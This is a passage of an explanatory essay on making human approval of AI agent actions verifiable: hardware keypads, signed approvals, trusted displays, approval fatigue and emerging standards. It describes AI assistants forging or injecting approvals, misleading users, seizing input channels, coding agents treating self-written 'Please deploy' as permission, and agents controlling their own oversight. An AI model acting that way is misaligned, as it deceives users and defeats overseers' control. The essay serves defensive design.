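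An involuntary reaction is also a poor substitute for permission. The user can't decide to withhold it, and a user who shows no alarm hasn't necessarily agreed to send the email. The reaction may work better as a prompt for a deliberate choice. In one experiment in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues, a robot choosing where to drill stopped when a brain decoder detected an error response, and the supervisor corrected it with a hand gesture. The combined system chose the right target 97.3% of the time, although the decoder was about 54% accurate. Only two people tested the decoder and three tested the gestures, so the figure is preliminary. For the keypad, a similar system could hold back an email whenever the user seemed to notice an error, and wait for her to press a key.

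### Following one press past the wire

Suppose the developers replace the keypad's cable with a dedicated wire to a small recorder that the assistant can't write to. Then the self-check routine can no longer create a false press by sending the keypad's code to the computer. The other designs protect different parts of the path.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the designs do about it |
|---|---|---|
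| The user judges the draft | The assistant misleads or pressures her | The room removes the benefit of influencing her actions outside, but not her scores inside. The terminal's balancing terms reduce the incentive to influence updates |
| Someone presses APPROVE | A colleague or a machine presses it | The room keeps everyone else away from the input. The button and the terminal need separate guards |
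| The signal travels to the computer | The assistant adds a false signal | A dedicated wire or encryption blocks this, as long as both ends are secure |
| Software matches the press to a draft | It chooses the wrong draft | None of the designs checks the match |
| The log stores the result | Someone changes it later | Holtman's guarded building makes this harder. The room protects the computer only while it stays sealed and its software works |
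| The training program updates the assistant | It reads a faulty row | None of the designs can tell it what the user meant |
| The assistant works out what its reward depends on | It concludes that reward follows the byte | The room's memory penalty discourages theories that involve outside events, but not every theory that leaves out the user |

A brain sensor bypasses the user's hand, but the signal still passes through the later steps. It also adds a decoding step, so the log stores a program's estimate of what the user noticed. Even if the developers made every connection tamper-proof, they could still train on a wrong judgement that was recorded accurately.

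### A keyboard is not a person

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raises a more basic objection to all such channels in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*. He imagines an AI that infers what its operator wants from keyboard input. The AI might seize the keyboard, or it might mistake a cat's typing for the operator's. A filter for cat typing might also remove something confusing but important that the operator had typed.

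Wentworth argues that better hardware only postpones the problem, because a person has no clear boundary where her output begins. Nothing in the world is "the entire output channel, and nothing but the output channel". He adds that making the AI uncertain about where the true channel is wouldn't help, because no such channel exists.

Protecting the person is just as hard to define. An AI that recognised its operator by her appearance could drug her without changing how she looked. Even without interference, people want different things when they are drunk, hungry or ten years older, and they sometimes drink because they want to be less inhibited. If the keypad recorded every press correctly, someone would still have to decide whether to count an APPROVE pressed late at night, when the operator may be tired or drunk.

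One commenter replied that people can always create a channel, and that the difficulty is making one nobody can hack. This narrows the problem to security, but even an unhackable channel doesn't help if the right person presses the key after reading a misleading summary.

Another commenter expected common sense to deal with most of these cases. A capable AI would need common sense for almost any useful task, and would learn it because it helps with prediction. It would know that a row of random letters probably came from a cat. Its developers would still have to make sure that it used this knowledge when interpreting instructions and wasn't trying to deceive them.

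Wentworth answered that knowledge of cats won't help if the AI's objective refers to the keyboard, because then the AI has no reason to care who typed. An AI can also fail to apply what it knows. Coding agents reportedly wrote "Please deploy" and took it for the user's instruction, although they could presumably have explained that users write their own messages.

The best reply to Wentworth is that, although no device can capture everything a person expresses, the keypad has to carry only one kind of judgement, whether the assistant may send this draft. It doesn't need to convey the user's tone of voice, unspoken doubts or views on other subjects. If she wants to say something more complicated, she can press REJECT and explain in the chat. Holtman makes a similar compromise. No sensor can reliably detect when an agent is manipulating people, so the terminal's design uses only signals that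 engineers know how to build.

Developers can also design a narrow channel to guard against one kind of error more than the other. A missed approval on the keypad delays the email, while a false one sends it when it shouldn't go out, so the developers can make approval hard to give by accident. If the user has to enter a four-digit code, a cat that hits four random digits has a one in 10,000 chance of approving the draft. A colleague who has watched the user type the code can still use it, but the developers can work on that problem without first defining what a person is.

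This reply answers the demand for all of a person's output, but only partly answers the demand for nothing else. Wentworth points out that even a system that relies on a person's judgements has to identify that person. How much this matters depends on what the keypad is for. If a press only gives permission to send one email, developers can decide in advance which presses count and enforce the rule with software outside the assistant. If the press is also used as a reward, training favours whatever tends to produce it, including a summary that omits the cancellation fee.

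## Can hardware prove that an approval came from a person?

Hardware can prove that a particular device signed a particular approval. If the device has its own screen and a fingerprint reader, the signature is also good evidence that a registered person approved what the screen showed. It is not evidence that the person read the request carefully or judged it well.

The keypad has no such hardware yet, so its log can't show who pressed APPROVE or which draft they meant.

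### One approval, from request to verification

A digital signature uses a pair of long numbers called keys, one private and one public. Suppose the developers give the keypad a secure chip that generates such a pair. The chip keeps the private key and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the public key to check the signatures, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature from the public key alone. Under W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys (which let people sign in without a password), nobody should ever see the private key, including the device's owner.

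The developers also need a gate, a separate computer that holds the password to the user's email account, so that the assistant can send email only through the gate. During setup, the gate stores the keypad's public key and checks an attestation, which is evidence, traceable to the manufacturer, that a genuine keypad generated the key. Without the attestation, the gate couldn't distinguish the keypad's key from one the assistant had made.

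When the assistant drafts the hotel cancellation, the approval goes as follows:

1. The assistant submits the draft to the gate. The gate stores it and calculates its digest, a 256-bit number that in practice identifies the exact text.
2. The gate picks a new random number and sends it to the keypad with the draft. W3C's sample code uses 32 random bytes and allows five minutes for a reply.
3. The keypad shows the recipient and the text on its own screen, which the assistant can't control.
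4. The user reads the draft and puts her finger on the APPROVE key, which contains a fingerprint reader.
5. The keypad signs the digest, the random number and her verdict together, and returns the signature.

If h is the digest and n is the random number, the keypad calculates

σ = Sign(private key, (h, n, APPROVE)),

and the gate accepts σ only if

Verify(public key, (h, n, APPROVE), σ) = 1.

The gate also checks that h matches the stored draft and that n is the unused, unexpired number it issued for that draft. It then marks n as used and sends the stored draft, not a new copy from the assistant. The messages can travel through the assistant's computer because any change to the signed parts makes the check fail, though the computer could still delay or lose them.

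| Part | False approval it guards against |
|---|---|
| Private key and signature | The self-check routine writes APPROVE into the log |
| Digest of the draft | Software matches her approval of one draft to another |
| Random number | A program submits last week's approval again |
| User-presence check | Software asks for a signature while nobody is at the keypad |
| Fingerprint | A colleague presses the key |
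| Trusted display | Her computer shows her a different draft from the one the keypad is signing |

The display helps only if the user notices that the draft is wrong and presses REJECT. The gate and the keypad can do the other checks without her.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a similar gateway that uses a passkey on the user's phone. They compare it to European payment rules from 2018, which link a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee. The payer has to see both, and changing either invalidates the code. A code for paying a hotel €40 can't authorise a payment of €400. For an email, the digest has to cover the equivalent details: the recipients, the text and any attachments.

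### Why a touch is not enough

A person can't give a secure approval through a computer that the agent fully controls. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the case where every message between the person and the service that decides whether to accept her approvals passes through the computer. No protocol can then accept all her honest approvals and reject every false one. Her reply depends only on what she receives and whether she approves. The agent can read everything she receives, so it can work out what she would send if she approved.

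Adding a trusted device makes a secure protocol possible if the device has protected links to both the user and the service. The user must be able to tell the device something the agent can't forge, or the device must be able to show her something the agent can't read, such as a one-time code for her to type. An attested key can provide a similar link between the device and the service.

An ordinary security key, which people touch to sign in, doesn't meet the condition for communicating with the user. A touch conveys a single "yes", and the key has no screen to show what the user is approving, so the user has to rely on the agent's computer for that. A keypad without a screen would have the same problem, even if its signatures were perfect.

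Breckenridge and colleagues found three types of existing standalone device that could meet both conditions. Banks and companies issue one type to their customers, and the other two are cryptocurrency wallets with screens, which would need new software. Codes from text messages, emails and authenticator apps did not qualify. The researchers also wrote their own phone app, Countersign, with about 800 lines of core code on the server and 150 for each kind of phone.

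Countersign shows the request on the phone's ordinary screen, so its guarantee depends on the phone's operating system. Ordinary Android phones used to have a feature that avoided this dependence, in which secure hardware displayed the request and signed a record of what it had displayed. That feature would best connect a person's approval to what she saw, but its developers deprecated it because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain.

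### Five claims a signature might support

A developer who finds a valid signature in the log might draw any of these conclusions from it:

| Claim | What supports it | What could still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| This device signed the approval | An attested key that can't leave the chip | A fault in the chip or in the manufacturer's security |
| Someone touched the device | A user-presence check | A machine that presses the key |
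| It was the authorised person | A fingerprint or PIN at every approval | Another person who has registered a fingerprint or knows the PIN |
| She saw this request | A trusted display, and a signature that covers what it showed | She didn't look at the screen |
| She judged it well | Nothing in the hardware | Haste, a misleading draft or bad advice |

Some designs provide evidence that a person touched the device without trying to identify that person. *A-Tag* (2026) describes a device that checks for a live person and then signs the digest of a file, without recording who the person is. Such a signature would help separate human actions from automated ones, but a visitor at the user's desk could produce it as easily as the user.

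Fingerprints and PINs only partly establish who gave an approval. According to W3C, repeated checks with the same credential indicate that the same user performed them, but that "user" may be several people who share a device. The evidence also depends on who registered the device. If a colleague set up the keypad in the user's name, the log would show valid approvals, but they would be the colleague's. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest registering the device before the agent gets control of the computer, but their proof doesn't cover the wider problem of identifying the person.

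A person may also want to let the assistant approve drafts for her. If she can copy the private key, she can give it to the assistant, and the gate can no longer distinguish its approvals from hers. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol strong if it can distinguish them even when the person wants to delegate, which requires an attestation that the key can't leave the device. With a strong protocol, she can still approve drafts without reading them, but she can't plausibly blame the assistant for those approvals.

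Hardware can establish that the keypad's screen displayed a request, but not that the person approving it saw it. A hotel email could fit on the screen in full, but a 40-page report would have to be summarized, and the person would have to trust whatever wrote the summary.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of the text shown to an approver matters, using 15 language models as approvers instead of people. When the models read the agent's own description of an action, they caught 30% of the attacks. When they read a card that trusted software had generated from the action itself, they caught 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The results show that the agent's description can hide what an approver needs to know, but the study didn't test how carefully people would read the card.

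In the same experiments, a separate device added no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's own computer. This is consistent with the proof by Breckenridge and colleagues, which concerns a computer that the agent has taken over. A developer who is confident that the agent can't take over the computer could start with the trusted card and add the device later.

The keypad provides no evidence that the rater used good judgement. W3C defines consent as including reading and understanding the request, and describes a gesture such as a touch only as a common way to indicate consent. Breckenridge and colleagues write that their signed approvals are "not evidence of due attention". If a rater copies a chatbot's verdict and presses the key herself, the signature is still valid.

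### Five bad approvals with valid signatures

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad. The user approves all 980 good requests and, by mistake, five of the bad ones, so the gate receives 985 approvals with valid signatures. If the self-check routine has also written 30 approvals, the gate rejects those because they have no signature. It still accepts the five bad requests because the user's approvals of them have valid signatures.

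Real reviewers may miss far more than a quarter of bad requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. At that rate, the user would sign about 17 of the 20 bad requests.

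Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of the drop may be because testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts, and so would make up more of those who got that far. But the drop also fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they receive more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product. The testers had no projects of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

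Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate is hard to interpret alone because careful and careless reviewers can have similar rates. In the example with 1,000 requests, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, the user who missed a quarter of the bad ones would approve 98.5%, and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they don't approve everything, though plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands do. To measure attention, developers need to know which requests were bad, so the planted commands are more informative than the approval rate.

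An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same planted commands, or 89%. Anthropic made it the default reviewer for several Claude Code plans in August 2026, in place of prompts for each action. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This favours using the keypad only for the actions that matter most and letting software screen the rest. The developers would then have to log the two kinds of approval separately, and a classifier's verdict should never carry a signature from the user's keypad.

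### What standards bodies and developers had done by late 2026

W3C published the current version of its standard in August 2026. It covers keys, random challenges and presence checks, which developers can reuse for approvals. But its purpose is to identify people signing in, and Kodathala and colleagues point out that a standard passkey signs the challenge without displaying it.

Standards specifically for agents were still being developed. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that develops passkey standards, announced in April that it was forming a working group on agent authentication and developing specifications for purchases by agents. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), the authentication group will define the boundary between a user's own actions and those an agent takes for her. A separate group will build on Google's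 Agent Payments Protocol and a Mastercard framework for keeping a shared record of what users approved. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still described the central question as unresolved. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he asked who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it.

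The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. In February, its cybersecurity centre issued a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, later told a conference that NIST was looking for baseline requirements, including ways to distinguish agents from people, and warned against "consent exhaustion". The centre has since released a summary of the responses, and its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

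Regulators have asked for human oversight without settling what counts as evidence of it. Breckenridge and colleagues make this point about the EU's AI Act and suggest that signed approvals could provide some of that evidence.

Developers had deployed many approval prompts, but few had the parts described here. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the software that runs agents, and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. In four of the eight runtimes where they could check, the action could change after it was approved but before it was executed. They could check seven for a limit on the number of approval requests an agent could make in one run, and none had one. Such a limit matters if people stop reading the requests after the first few dozen.

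Some newer designs tie each approval to a specific action. Kodathala and colleagues propose one in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), and credit Google's protocol and a Microsoft design with doing so earlier. Their system would ask for approval only of actions on a list agreed in advance, and would show the user exactly what she was signing. Nobody has built it in full, and they leave it to future studies to test whether people would read the prompts. McConvey (2026) reports in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* that a biometrics company has also proposed attaching a provider's assurance of human presence to a machine-readable action.

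### What the gate enforces and what the model believes

The gate requires a valid signature regardless of what the assistant believes. Coding agents have reportedly written a user's permission themselves and then acted on it. If the keypad assistant did this and submitted the email, the gate would find no valid signature and block it.

This protection covers only what passes through the gate. If the user has left her email account open in a browser that the assistant can use, the assistant can use the account without passing the gate's signature check. The developers therefore have to decide which actions to protect and give the gate sole control of each one. Breckenridge and colleagues consider it an open problem to extend this separation to the infrastructure that runs the most capable models, where an agent might be able to control its own oversight.

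A second gate can protect the training data by discarding any row without a valid signature. If the demonstration script sent the old keypad's code, its 200 rows would have had no signatures, and this gate would have kept them out of training.

For this to work, the keypad has to sign rejections as well as approvals, and the developers have to look for missing rows. The user's own 800 rows in that log contain 500 approvals and 300 rejections. If 100 rejections disappeared, the approval rate would rise from 62.5% to 71%, even though every remaining signature would be valid. The gate issued a random number for each request, so it can list the requests that got no answer. Many will have a harmless explanation, since the user might have been at lunch, but a long list of unanswered requests about one kind of draft should be investigated.

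Developers might also have the gate send the assistant the result, in a message such as "approval verified". The model receives this message as more text. The assistant can't verify a signature by reading it, and if it runs a program to check, the program's answer also arrives as text. The assistant might apply the message to the wrong draft, or write a similar sentence itself and later mistake it for the gate's. The message can still signal when to start the next task, as long as nothing important depends on the assistant interpreting it correctly.

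The gate can make a mistaken belief harder to notice. In the test with the keypad unplugged, sending the email was one sign of source misattribution. With a gate, the email stays unsent in that test whatever the assistant believes, so the experimenters would have to record whether the assistant tried to send it. They would also still need to ask it who approved the draft, because an assistant that can't send the email can still tell the user that she approved it.
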